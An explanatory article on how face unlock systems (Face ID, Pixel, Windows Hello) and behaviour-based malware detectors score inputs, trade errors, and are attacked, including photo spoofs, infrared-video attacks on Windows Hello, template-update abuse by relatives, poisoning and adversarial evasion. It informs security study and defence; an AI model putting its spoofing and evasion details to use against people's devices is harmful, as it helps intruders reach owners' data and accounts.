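# Face unlock and behaviour-based malware detection: how these deep learning security systems fail and are attacked

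## What the two systems decide and how they can fail

Face unlock opens a phone or laptop when the face in front of its camera matches the owner's. Behaviour-based malware detection looks for malicious programs by recording what a program does as it runs, such as which files it opens and which other programs it starts. Both now commonly use deep learning, in which engineers train neural networks with many layers on large collections of examples instead of writing rules by hand to identify the owner's face or a dangerous program.

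Face unlock and behaviour-based malware detection serve different purposes, but they are the same kind of security mechanism. In both, a model scores an observation, a threshold converts the score into a yes or a no, and someone has a motive to make the answer wrong.

### Scores and thresholds

In face unlock, a network converts an image of a face into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, so that embeddings of the same person lie close together. During setup, the device stores one or more embeddings of its owner's face as a *template*. At each later attempt, it compares a new embedding with the template and computes a similarity score. According to slides from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the decision then depends only on whether the score is above a threshold, which the system's owner sets "to implement a policy". For a phone, the system's owner is in practice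 the manufacturer.

A malware detector works on a *trace*, the recorded sequence of actions that a program takes when it runs. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a model *f* that gives the trace *x* a score *f(x)*, its estimate of the probability that the program is malicious. The detector flags the program if *f(x)* ≥ τ. The vendor can adjust the threshold τ without retraining the model.

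Someone trying to get into a phone must push the score above the threshold for one particular template, so resembling some other person doesn't help. A malware author must keep the score below the threshold and has many more ways to succeed, because the trace can resemble that of a text editor, an installer or a program nobody has seen before, as long as it looks harmless. But the malicious program must still do its damage while looking harmless, whereas a mask only has to look like the owner.

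### Two errors and the trade between them

A face unlock can let in the wrong person or refuse the right one. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of randomly chosen strangers whom the device accepts as the owner, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of the owner's attempts that it refuses. NIST, which tests by comparing pairs of photographs, uses the terms false match and false non-match. For malware detectors, the usual measures are the *true-positive rate*, the share of malicious programs that the detector flags, and the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless programs that it flags.

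Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A higher threshold makes a phone stricter, so fewer strangers get in but the owner has to try again more often. It makes a malware detector more lenient, so it raises fewer false alarms but misses more malware. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes the two extremes. A detector that flags everything catches every attack but also raises an alarm on every harmless event, while one that flags nothing raises no false alarms but catches no attacks. Every usable setting lies on a curve between those two points.

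One rate quoted alone therefore means little. A detector that flags 99% of programs at random will have a 99% true-positive rate, but it will also flag 99% of harmless programs. Testers fix one error rate and report the other. NIST's continuing test of face-matching algorithms fixes the false-match rate at 1 in 1,000,000. At that setting, an algorithm that ranked 112th among more than 350 on border photographs wrongly rejected about 1.1% of genuine pairs, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* (March 2026).

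In practice, the threshold can't be made much stricter mostly because legitimate users would be inconvenienced. Nearly every face that a phone scans is its owner's, and nearly every program on an office computer is harmless, so the errors people meet every day are refused owners and blocked harmless programs. Android's guidance for phone makers, *Measure biometric unlock security*, pairs a false rejection rate of 10% with a false acceptance rate of 1 in 50,000. A manufacturer could lower the false acceptance rate further, but owners would then have to retry more often.

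### Five tries by a stranger

Suppose a stranger picks up a phone with a false acceptance rate of 1 in 50,000 and gets five tries. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* gives that number as the limit on Apple devices, which demand the passcode after five failed matches. If each try is an independent draw, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)⁵ ≈ 5/50,000 = 1/10,000.

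The five tries are not fully independent, because the stranger has the same face each time. The true chance for one person probably lies between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 10,000. Apple's Face ID measures the shape of the face in infrared light. Apple states that the odds of a random person unlocking it are less than 1 in 1,000,000, or less than 1 in 500,000 if the user has enrolled two appearances.

All of these figures are for strangers drawn at random, so they do not apply to relatives. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, ran face-matching algorithms on photographs of twins, with the threshold set so that 1 in 10,000 same-sex pairs of unrelated people would match. Five of the most accurate algorithms matched identical twins in more than 99% of comparisons, and same-sex fraternal twins in roughly 78% to 85%. More accurate algorithms were no better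 at telling twins apart. A stricter threshold would not help either, because one strict enough to separate twins would raise false rejections to what they call "operationally useless levels". They tested prototypes on ordinary photographs, so the percentages do not apply to a phone that also measures depth. However, Apple also warns that a false match is more likely for twins, for siblings who look like the user and for children under 13.

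A fake made to resemble the owner is even further from a random draw, so the false acceptance rate doesn't measure the risk it poses. Android uses a separate measure, the *spoof acceptance rate*, which is how often the device accepts a copy of the owner's face, such as a photograph or a mask. For its strongest class of biometric unlock, Android allows a rate of up to 7%, 3,500 times the 1 in 50,000 it allows for strangers. With five independent tries at 7% each, an attacker's chance of getting in is 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%, compared with 0.01% for a stranger. That 30% is a ceiling, based on tests in which the tester first searches for the angle and position where the device is weakest. The average may also hide large differences between owners, with one person's photograph working nearly every time and another's never. Still, the spoof acceptance rate is the right figure for judging how well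 a phone resists a thief with a good picture of its owner.

### Alarms on an ordinary day

Malware detection is difficult because harmless program runs far outnumber malicious ones. A company's computers might record 1,000,000 harmless runs and 100 malicious ones in a day. If its detector has a false-positive rate of 1% and a true-positive rate of 49%, it will catch 49 of the malicious runs and raise 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 in 200 alarms will be malware. These rates are close to what Kaya and colleagues measured for detectors trained and tested on recordings from users' own computers.

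People tend to expect something much better from "1% false positives", because they forget how rare the thing sought is. Statisticians call this the *base-rate fallacy*. Axelsson introduces it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000: a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the few errors among the many healthy people outnumber the correct results among the few sick ones. If *p* is the share of runs that are malicious, the share of alarms that are real is

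*p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR stand for the true-positive and false-positive rates. In the imagined company *p* is about 1 in 10,000, the same as in the medical example. Keeping the 49 catches and changing only the false-positive rate gives this:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Malicious runs caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 49 | 0.5% |
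| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 49 | 4.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 49 | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 49 | 98% |

At a false alarm rate of one in a million, the analyst has 50 alarms to read, and 49 of them are real. But the third column assumes that the detector still catches 49 malicious runs at this rate. A vendor who reaches the lower rate by raising the threshold will catch fewer, and how many fewer depends on how the detector's catch rate changes with the threshold. If it caught only 10, then 10 of 11 alarms would be real and 90 malicious runs would go unnoticed.

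The example also overstates the analysts' work because it counts runs, while Kaya and colleagues counted programs. An analyst who has cleared a popular program once can silence its later alarms.

Axelsson considered a small network with 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. He found that even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be genuine, and he expected the person on duty to learn to ignore the alarms altogether. He acknowledged that his intrusion counts were assumptions, but the conclusion holds under any plausible change to them. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complains that it is still unclear in the field how low a "low" false-alarm rate must be.

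### Routes to a wrong verdict

Both systems can make mistakes without an attacker. A phone may unlock for its owner's sister, or a malware detector may mistake a backup program that rewrites thousands of files for ransomware encrypting them. Such errors become more common under *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it processes in use. Researchers call this shift *concept drift* when it builds up over time, as new families of malware replace old ones. Kaya and colleagues cite earlier work in which a malware detector's performance fell by more than half in two years. They also found a shift that appears on the first day of use, when a vendor trains a detector on recordings from a *sandbox*, an isolated test machine, and then installs it on real computers.

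In *evasion*, an attacker alters the input at the time of use so that a trained model misjudges it. Examples include holding up a photograph, wearing a mask, and rewriting a malicious program so that its trace looks innocent. Crude evasion is common. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a classification of attacks published by NIST, that the identity-checking service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, many of them aimed at unemployment benefits. People wore masks or used deepfakes and pictures of others. ID.me checks identities remotely rather than unlocking phones, and the figure doesn't show how many attempts succeeded. A photograph of the owner is an unusual case of evasion because the face-matching network correctly identifies the face as the owner's. The error occurs in *liveness detection*,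 the part of the system that should establish whether a live person is in front of the camera.

*Poisoning* happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data developers use to train or update a model. Malware vendors are exposed to it because they keep retraining on new programs, many of which come from collections that outsiders contribute to. A face unlock system that updates its template after successful unlocks faces a similar but smaller risk. Instead of a missed detection, the attacker may want to make the system useless to its legitimate users, which Vassilev and colleagues list as an attack on availability. For example, a company may well switch off a malware detector that keeps blocking ordinary software.

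Finally, an attacker can bypass the model by feeding false images into the system behind the camera, replacing the stored template, or stopping the program that records the traces. These attacks work however accurate the network is. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity, but Android includes them when it assesses a biometric system. It counts the path from sensor to decision as secure only if an attacker who controls the core of the operating system still cannot read raw biometric data or insert synthetic data. The simplest bypass needs no technical skill. Apple lets the user enter the passcode at any time instead of showing a face, so a thief who has watched the owner type it can do the same.

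### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misjudges it. In the best-known cases, a person cannot see the alteration. According to Vassilev and colleagues, two research groups independently discovered in 2013 that an attacker can compute such changes rather than guess at them. A neural network's score varies smoothly with its input numbers, so calculus can give a slope for each number that shows whether increasing it slightly would raise or lower the score. This set of slopes is called the *gradient*, and developers use the same kind of quantity to train the network. The attacker looks for a change δ, small by some chosen measure, that moves the score across the threshold. For malware, the aim is *f(x + δ)* < τ; for a face, it is a similarity to the owner's template above the phone's threshold. An image has many thousands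 of pixels, and shifts too slight to notice in each of them can add up to a large change in the score. One proposed explanation is that networks rely on patterns that help predict the right answer but mean nothing to a human eye.

Outside the laboratory, the attacker can rarely edit *x* directly. A pattern worn on the face reaches the network through a camera, so it has to work at different distances and angles and in different light. Programs are even harder to alter, because an action such as opening a file either happens or does not, and so cannot be changed slightly in the way a pixel can be made one per cent brighter. The altered program must also still run and do what its author wants. Vassilev and colleagues note that methods developed for images produced examples that could not exist in reality when researchers applied them to security data.

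Real attackers often don't use mathematical methods. The same paper describes a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. The sample leaves out any page that fooled the detector completely, so more sophisticated attacks may exist outside it.

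### What the attacker knows

Computing a gradient requires the model itself. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and design. Few real attackers know this much, but white-box tests show how a system holds up in the worst case. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can only submit inputs and watch the results. In a *grey-box* attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's design but not the values set in training.

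If the system reveals its scores, a black-box attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to an input and measuring how the score changes. If it reveals only verdicts, the attacker learns nothing until an input crosses the threshold, and must search for the boundary by trial and error. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Adversarial examples often *transfer*, meaning that an input computed against one model also misleads another, so an attacker can develop the input on a substitute model and send the target hardly any queries.

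A locked phone shows only whether it has opened, and an iPhone allows only five failed attempts, so an attacker can't run a search of several hundred queries on the victim's own device. The attacker has to prepare the attack beforehand, on a substitute model or another phone of the same make. A malware author who can install the victim's security product on a spare computer can test many versions of a program against it without the victim seeing any of the failures.

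## How a face unlock decides whether to open

A phone that unlocks by face makes several checks in a row and stays locked if any of them fails. Apple describes the sequence for Face ID, the system on its iPhones and some iPads, in a public security guide. Google and Microsoft use different cameras and make some of the checks differently.

### Finding and capturing the face

Face ID starts when the user raises the phone or taps its screen, when a notification arrives, or when an app requests Face ID authentication. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, the TrueDepth camera, a group of sensors on the front of the phone, then looks for a face. It works best 25 to 50 cm from the face, according to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*.

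Once the camera has found a face, a neural network checks whether the person's eyes are open and directed at the device. This attention check makes it harder to unlock a phone by holding it in front of its sleeping owner. Users can turn the check off, and it switches off automatically with VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader for people who are blind or have low vision. It always stays on for users who unlock while wearing a face mask. The check does not test identity, so a stranger who looks at the phone will pass it.

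The phone then projects thousands of infrared dots, invisible to the eye, and photographs where they land. Apple's *Face ID Security* (2017), written for the first phone with Face ID, puts the number of dots at over 30,000. In systems of this kind, the camera sits slightly to one side of the projector, so a dot on the nose shifts by a different amount from a dot on the cheek. The phone can use these shifts to calculate a *depth map*, a record of how far away each part of the face is. The camera also takes a flat infrared image.

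For each unlock, the camera takes several depth maps and flat images in a random order and projects a random dot pattern specific to that device. Apple says only that these measures counter "both digital and physical spoofs". Presumably, a recording of an earlier unlock would have its images in the wrong order, and a recording from another phone would show the wrong pattern. The camera also digitally signs the data and sends it to the Secure Enclave, an isolated processor with its own protected memory. The signature lets the Secure Enclave confirm that the data came from the camera and that nobody changed it on the way.

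In September 2026, Apple changed the hardware so that the iPhone 18 Pro's infrared parts work through the screen, and halved the pixel density above them to let the light pass, according to Clubic's *iPhone 18 Pro*. These phones also collect extra image data during an unlock and process it in a second isolated area, the Secure Exclave. This data could help with matching, detecting fakes or just checking image quality, but its purpose is unconfirmed, according to Biometric Update's *Apple adds supplemental image processing to iPhone 18 Pro Face ID*.

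### Separate networks for liveness and identity

Inside the Secure Enclave, one set of neural networks compares the face with the owner's, and a separate network checks for photographs and masks. A photograph that passes the matching networks must also get past the separate one. According to *Facial matching security*, Apple developed the matching networks using over a billion images, including infrared and depth images from studies conducted with participants' consent. Apple does not explain which check runs first or how the phone combines the results.

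The matching networks turn the depth maps and infrared images into an embedding, which Apple calls a "mathematical representation". The template holds several embeddings that the phone made from a variety of poses during enrolment. The phone discards the images as soon as it has calculated the embedding.

### How engineers train a matching network

Apple does not say which training method it used. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known one. Its largest single training run with published details used 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people. Software cropped each face to 112 by 112 pixels and aligned it using five points on the face. The network then turned the crop into an embedding of 512 numbers.

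During training, the network learns to identify which of the 85,000 people appears in each photograph. Each person has a *centre*, another list of 512 numbers, which training adjusts along with the network. The software scales all embeddings and centres to a fixed length, so only the angle between them matters. The cosine of that angle is 1 when two lists point in the same direction (0°) and falls to 0 at 90°.

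Training reduces a number called the *loss*, which is high when the network's answer is poor. For a single photograph, the ArcFace loss is

loss = −log [*A* / (*A* + *B*)],

where *A* = e^(*s* · cos(*θ* + *m*)), and *B* is the sum of e^(*s* · cos *θⱼ*) over every other person *j*.

Here *θ* is the angle between the photograph's embedding and the correct person's centre, and *θⱼ* is the angle to the centre of person *j*. The scale *s*, which Deng and colleagues set to 64, magnifies differences between cosines. The margin *m* is 0.5 radians, or about 29°. Training averages the loss over batches of 512 photographs.

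The margin deliberately makes the training task harder. Suppose there are only two people, and a photograph lies 40° from the correct centre and 60° from the other. Without the margin, the cosines are 0.77 and 0.50 and the loss is almost zero, so training would leave the photograph where it is. With the margin, the formula uses 68.6° instead of 40°, which lowers the cosine to 0.36 and raises the loss to about 8.7. Training therefore keeps pulling the photograph towards the correct centre until it is about 29° closer to that centre than to the other. As a result, each person's photographs form a tight cluster, with wide gaps between clusters.

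After training, engineers discard the centres and keep the part of the network that produces embeddings. This part also works for people who were not in the training photographs, which is essential for a phone because the manufacturer trains the network without photographs of the buyer.

### Comparing two faces

To compare a template *a* with a new embedding *b*, the usual rule is to accept if the *cosine similarity* is at least the threshold *t*:

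cos *θ* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|) ≥ *t*.

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and |*a*| and |*b*| are the lists' lengths as vectors. In a simplified example, embeddings have three numbers instead of 512, and the owner's template is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Every list in this example has length 1, so only the top of the fraction matters. The owner's face in good light gives (0.8, 0.6, 0), so the top is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96.

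| Person at the camera | New embedding | Cosine similarity | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner in good light | (0.80, 0.60, 0) | 0.96 | opens | opens |
| Owner in dark sunglasses | (0.60, 0.48, 0.64) | 0.74 | opens | stays locked |
| Owner's sister | (0.80, 0.36, 0.48) | 0.77 | opens | stays locked |
| Stranger | (0, 0.60, 0.80) | 0.48 | stays locked | stays locked |

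In this invented example, the owner's sister scores higher than the owner in sunglasses, so any threshold that admits the owner also admits her sister. To admit only the owner, the manufacturer would need a better network or a better picture.

Real embeddings usually separate people well. In one of the smaller networks that Deng and colleagues trained, test photographs lay on average 28° from the centre of the same person's photographs (a cosine of about 0.88), while the nearest other person's centre was on average 67° away (about 0.40). Separation is harder when photographs differ greatly in age or pose. Their larger network judged correctly whether two photographs showed the same person in 99.8% of pairs from a standard collection, but in only 95.5% when the photographs were taken years apart and 92.1% when the pose differed greatly. Updating the template deals with changes over time, and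 enrolling the owner in several poses, as Face ID does, reduces the pose problem.

### Releasing the key or asking for the passcode

A match unlocks the phone's encrypted files as well as its screen. The Secure Enclave holds the keys to these files. Apple's *Uses for Optic ID, Face ID, and Touch ID* explains that, with Face ID off, the Secure Enclave discards the keys to the most strongly protected files whenever the phone locks, and the user must enter the passcode to get the files back. With Face ID on, it keeps these keys but encrypts them with another key, which it gives to its face-matching subsystem. A successful match releases that other key, and the phone opens. Face ID therefore lets the user open these files without the passcode, but it leaves their keys on the locked phone in encrypted form.

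The Secure Enclave discards the further key when the phone restarts, so no face or mask can open the phone until someone enters the passcode. The same happens after five failed matches, after a remote lock command, and after 48 hours without an unlock. The phone also asks for the passcode if nobody has entered it for six and a half days and Face ID has not opened the phone in the past four hours. An owner who fears that someone will hold the phone up to their face can require the passcode by holding a volume button and the side button for two seconds. Some actions, such as erasing the phone or changing the passcode, always require the passcode.

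### What Apple's error figures leave out

Apple's limit of 1 false match per 1,000,000 random strangers also applies to people who unlock with a face mask on. The risk is already higher for twins, similar-looking siblings and children under 13, and Apple warns that the mask setting increases it further. Apple gives no figure for any of these groups, and in 2017 it said only that the probability of a false match was "different" for them.

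Apple's published account also omits the threshold, the design of the networks, the false rejection rate, the spoof acceptance rate and the number of people Apple tested to establish its limit. Without the false rejection rate, nobody outside the company can tell how much inconvenience that limit causes.

Microsoft's *Windows Hello biometric requirements* gives a formula for how many comparisons such a test needs. Supporting a claimed rate of 1 in 100,000 with 96% confidence takes 2.5 million comparisons, which about 2,237 people can provide if each is compared with every other. By the same formula, Apple's claim would require 25 million comparisons and about 7,100 people. However, the pairs are not independent, because each person appears in thousands of them, so a few faces that resemble many others could distort the result.

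### Templates that change, and relatives who know the passcode

Faces change as people age, grow beards or start wearing make-up, so Face ID adds to its template over time. After a successful match, it may keep the new representation if the quality is good enough, use it for a limited number of further matches, and then discard it.

Face ID can also add to the template after a failed match. If the score is too low to open the phone but above a second, lower threshold, and the user immediately enters the passcode, the phone captures the face again and adds the new representation to the template. An owner who has just shaved off a beard may therefore need the passcode only once before Face ID works again. The phone discards the addition after a limited number of matches, or sooner if the user stops matching against it. Apple doesn't publish the second threshold or the number of matches.

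Entering the right passcode doesn't prove that a person is the owner. Suppose the phone in the earlier example opens at a score of 0.80 and treats anything from 0.70 to 0.80 as a near miss. The sister scores 0.77, so the phone refuses her. If she then enters a passcode she shares with the owner, the phone may add her face to the template. At her next attempt, it could compare her with a picture of herself, and she might well get in. A stranger who learned the passcode would score 0.48, too low for the phone to add their face.

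A sister who knows the passcode could already open the phone, but not an app that requires a face match and refuses the passcode. Apple gives app developers this option, and a banking app that used it would keep her out until the phone had added her face to the template. Changing the passcode might not end her access, because Apple does not list it among the events that remove the added data. Resetting Face ID does remove it. Apple says the updating process minimises false acceptance, but it has published no test with relatives who share a passcode.

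### Google's single camera

Since the Pixel 7, Google's Pixel phones have recognised faces with an ordinary front camera, without the dot projector and infrared camera that the Pixel 4 had. 9to5Google notes that a camera with dual-pixel autofocus, which measures the small difference between two views through the same lens, can produce a depth map of the face. But Google credits advances in machine learning for the Pixel 8's Face Unlock meeting the requirements of Android's strongest biometric class, which lets people use it for payments and banking apps.

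Setup on Google's Pixel resembles Apple's. The owner shows the camera their face from different angles, and the phone builds a model that never leaves the device. Google's *Unlock your Pixel device with your face* says that images from later use update this model, but it doesn't say whether the phone also updates it when a failed match is followed by the PIN. The owner can choose to turn on the attention check. Google warns that another person can open the phone by holding it up to the owner's face, and that it may open for someone who looks a lot like the owner, "like an identical sibling".

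The resemblance may not need to be that close. Android Authority's *Pixel 8 Pro Face Unlock fooled by user's brother* (2023) describes an owner whose non-identical brother could reportedly open the phone every time. The website had found only one such report, which shows that the error can happen but not how often.

A camera without its own infrared light also needs light from elsewhere, and Google warns that Face Unlock may fail in the dark. Google advertises the Pixel 11's version as faster, more secure and more accurate in low light, according to TuttoAndroid's *La serie Google Pixel 11 ha migliorato il sistema di sblocco* (2026), which gives no error rates. *Here's how Google plans to let you use Pixel's face unlock* (Gangwar and AssembleDebug, 2026) describes unfinished code in a test version of Android that would brighten the screen to light up the user's face, by default only when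 the camera can already see part of a face. Google has not announced the feature and may never release it.

### Windows Hello's infrared camera

Windows Hello, the sign-in system for Windows computers, uses a near-infrared camera, which detects light just beyond the red that people can see. Microsoft's *Windows Hello face authentication* explains that a colour camera must raise its brightness or exposure in poor light, which degrades the picture. An infrared image looks much the same in a dim room and beside a bright window. Microsoft adds that infrared stops the easiest fakes, because faces in ordinary photographs and on LCD screens do not show up in infrared images.

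The software finds the face and marks points such as the eyes, nose and mouth. It then checks that the head is turned no more than 15 degrees from the camera. Next, it takes thousands of samples around the marked points and summarises the differences between light and dark as a representation of the face. This description, written for Windows 10, includes no depth map or neural network in this step, although machine learning sets the threshold for a match.

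Microsoft raises the threshold when several people enrol on the same computer. Each additional person adds a template that a stranger could match by chance, so with a fixed threshold, enrolling *k* people would make a false match roughly *k* times as likely. The higher threshold offsets that increase but causes more refusals. Apple instead lets its stated limit on the risk of a false match double when a user enrols a second appearance.

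Microsoft states that Windows Hello facial recognition, with one enrolled user, has a false acceptance rate below 1 in 100,000 and a true acceptance rate above 95%, so it may refuse up to 1 in 20 genuine attempts. Microsoft's *Why didn't Windows Hello facial recognition recognize me?* lists things that can cause a refusal, including harsh light from one side, hats, and some make-up that infrared cameras pick up. Microsoft advises people to enrol again if they sometimes wear certain glasses, their face has changed a lot, or they use the computer in sunshine, which contains near-infrared light.

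Since an April 2025 update, Microsoft's face sign-in has required the colour camera to detect a face as well as the infrared camera. Sign-in can therefore fail in low light, where infrared still works, or when the colour camera's lens is covered. Microsoft says it made this change deliberately, for security.

On Windows, a successful match also unlocks a key. Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business* describes how this works in the version for organisations. The software that identifies the user also checks for fakes, then issues a ticket that lets Windows decrypt a stored secret. That secret unlocks a key in the computer's Trusted Platform Module, a component that protects cryptographic keys, and the module uses the key to sign the user in. According to the same analysis, an attacker with administrator rights can alter the template database used for matching.

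## Photographs, infrared screens and masks shown to the camera

In a *presentation attack*, someone shows a fake of the owner's face to the device's real camera. The fake only has to reproduce the signals that the device checks. A printed photograph costs almost nothing but reproduces only how the face looks in visible light. Researchers have built a screen for less than $400 that adds movement and infrared light, and custom masks for about $2,000 each that add depth.

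### Printed photographs

A clear photograph of the owner usually passes the face-matching check, so the phone needs another way to detect the fake. It can check for depth, blinking or movement, which a photograph lacks. But most Android phones, especially cheap and mid-priced ones, capture only a flat image of the face, and many cannot reliably tell whether that image shows a person or a print.

Speight reports in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* that a printed photograph of the owner unlocked 133 of the 208 phones (64%) that Which?, a British consumer organisation, has tested in the laboratory since October 2022. The phones that failed came from 13 brands, including Samsung, Xiaomi, Motorola, OnePlus and Oppo.

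The share of phones that failed was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. Speight describes these changes as a 35% jump followed by a 13% improvement, each relative to the previous year. The rate rose by 19 percentage points and then fell by 9, so a larger share failed in 2025 than in 2023. Which? chose the models, and testing more cheap phones in a given year would probably raise the failure rate even if no manufacturer had changed anything.

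Apple's iPhones, the Pixel 8, 9 and 10, and some of Honor's "Pro" models passed the photograph test. Apple and Honor measure depth with projected dots. The Pixels have no dot projector, so a phone doesn't need one to reject a photograph. Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones also passed, although the Galaxy S25 range had failed.

The Which? results can't be compared with a spoof acceptance rate because they give only a pass or fail for each phone. If a laboratory showed a phone ten photographs and passed it only if it rejected them all, a phone that accepts 7% of photographs, the most that Android allows for its strongest class, would pass about half the time (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48). A phone that accepts 20% would pass about one time in ten. A phone that passes may therefore still open for some photographs, and a fail doesn't show how many tries a thief would need.

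### The manufacturers' replies

Several manufacturers told Which? that they offer face unlock for convenience, not strong security. Honor said photographs, videos and silicone masks can trick 2D face recognition, and recommended its "Pro" models for banking. Motorola recommended a PIN, password or pattern, and said its phones require one after a restart or four hours without use. Fairphone said its system belongs to Class 1, the weakest of Android's three classes, so Android blocks financial apps from relying on it. Fairphone also called this class a widely adopted standard that "inherently shares the same limitations", according to STV News' *'Face unlock' feature can be tricked by photos on 60% of phones*. Oppo and Nothing did not comment.

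The restriction on financial apps protects payments, and most British banking apps ask for a fingerprint or PIN instead. But a thief who reaches the home screen can read messages, look through photographs and send email from the owner's account. Many online services let users reset a password by email, so the thief may be able to take over accounts that never used face unlock. Motorola's four-hour limit does not protect someone whose phone is stolen while they are using it.

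The manufacturers and Which? also disagree about warnings. Which? considers a warning adequate only if it appears in the main setup process and states explicitly that a photograph or a similar-looking person could open the phone. Xiaomi gave such a warning on 26 vulnerable phones tested between 2023 and 2025, and Samsung on nine. Motorola and OnePlus together released 27 vulnerable models without one. OnePlus replied that users must read a statement before turning the feature on. The statement says that face recognition is less secure than a fingerprint or PIN and that a similar-looking object or person could fool it in rare cases. "Rare" would be accurate if it meant that few thieves try this, but it is misleading if it refers to how often a photograph works, since Which? found these phones easy to fool.

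### Earlier and later counts

In 2019, the Dutch consumer organisation Consumentenbond found that photographs could unlock 42 of 110 phones, according to Biometric Update's *More than a third of smartphone facial biometric systems defeated with photo*. The photographs came from sources such as social media and security cameras. Sophos News' *A photo will unlock many Android phones using facial recognition* (2019) adds that selfies taken on another phone also worked, and that Consumentenbond published little about its method.

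In its 2019 total, Consumentenbond counted versions of the same model with different storage, or with one or two SIM cards, as separate phones, according to WeLiveSecurity (2019). Another group of phones, mostly made by LG, could be unlocked with a photograph only on less strict face recognition settings.

Consumentenbond has since published a newer count, which TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* reports. Which?'s *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo* gives an early count from the British tests. The four totals are:

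| Organisation | Phones covered | Tested | Opened for a photograph | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumentenbond | Published in 2019 | 110 | 42 | 38% |
| Which? | Early tests, from August 2022 | 48 | 19 | 40% |
| Which? | All tests since October 2022 | 208 | 133 | 64% |
| Consumentenbond | Tested since June 2023 and still on sale | 133 | 92 | 69% |

The two recent totals are not fully independent. Both organisations failed the OnePlus 15 and phones from the Galaxy S25 range, for example. The older and newer tests also cover different mixes of brands and prices, so the rise from about 40% to more than 60% doesn't show that any particular manufacturer's software got worse. Many new phones still have the weakness after seven years of publicity.

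A high price does not guarantee protection. Samsung's S25 Ultra, which costs €1,250, failed the recent Dutch tests. Apple and Google were the only manufacturers whose tested phones all passed. Consumentenbond's director, Sandra Molenaar, thinks warnings are not enough and that manufacturers should offer good face recognition or none at all.

### Why infrared seemed safe

An ordinary liquid-crystal display held up to Windows Hello's infrared camera appears as a black rectangle, because its white backlight emits almost none of the infrared light that the camera detects. An attacker would need a display that shows video in infrared, which no company had an obvious reason to make because people can't see infrared.

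Many engineers therefore treated infrared as a defence in itself. *The Invisible Threat* (George and Marcel, 2025) still lists greater resistance to presentation attacks among its advantages. The defence depended on attackers not having a screen that could show a face in infrared, because a completely flat image could still pass.

In *Red Bleed*, Hu, Wang and Chang (2025) built an infrared screen by modifying an ordinary liquid-crystal panel, with parts that cost less than $400 in total. The screen was 5.5 inches across, much smaller than a face, but it still worked because a single camera can't distinguish a small picture close to the lens from a larger face further away.

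Researchers enrolled 22 volunteers from seven countries, aged from their twenties to their sixties, in Windows Hello on a Windows 11 laptop with default settings. They recorded a few seconds of infrared video of each face, then played it to camera modules from HP, Dell and Lenovo. They made 20 attempts per volunteer on each module, and all 1,320 succeeded. Microsoft claims that Windows Hello accepts the real owner more than 95% of the time, so in this test the video worked at least as reliably as the owner's real face would be expected to.

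The quality of the recording mattered. In an earlier trial with one volunteer, a lower-resolution video from the HP module's own camera opened the Lenovo module in only 55% of attempts. A still infrared photograph failed. Hu and colleagues think Microsoft had added a check for changes over time after researchers fooled earlier versions with still pictures. Such a check would stop a photograph but not a recording of a live face, which contains natural movement.

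### Turning colour pictures into infrared video

A thief is unlikely to have an infrared video of the victim, but colour pictures are much easier to find, on social media or in recorded video calls. Converting them to infrared is difficult and takes more than removing the colour, because skin, hair and eyes reflect infrared differently from visible light, and the difference varies across the face.

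Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to convert visible-light pictures of a face into infrared ones. The network compresses a picture into a short list of numbers that describes the face, then builds a new picture from the list. One part of the network builds visible-light pictures and another builds infrared ones. Training pushes the network to produce similar lists for visible and infrared pictures of the same person. The team could then put in a colour picture of the victim and build an infrared picture from its list. They repeated this for many frames to produce a video.

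The researchers trained the network on a public collection of visible-light and infrared photographs of 725 people. This was too few for the network to work well on faces outside the collection, so they added matching colour and infrared pictures of each victim to the training data. The converted videos opened the HP module in 97.73% of attempts with nine such pairs per victim, and in 61.25% with one pair.

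With 20 attempts for each of 22 volunteers, 97.73% means 430 successes out of 440. All ten failures came from one volunteer, a white American whose video worked in only half of the attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that this happened because almost everyone in the training data was from Asia. The figure for one pair would mean 269.5 successes out of 440, which is impossible, so that test probably included fewer volunteers or attempts.

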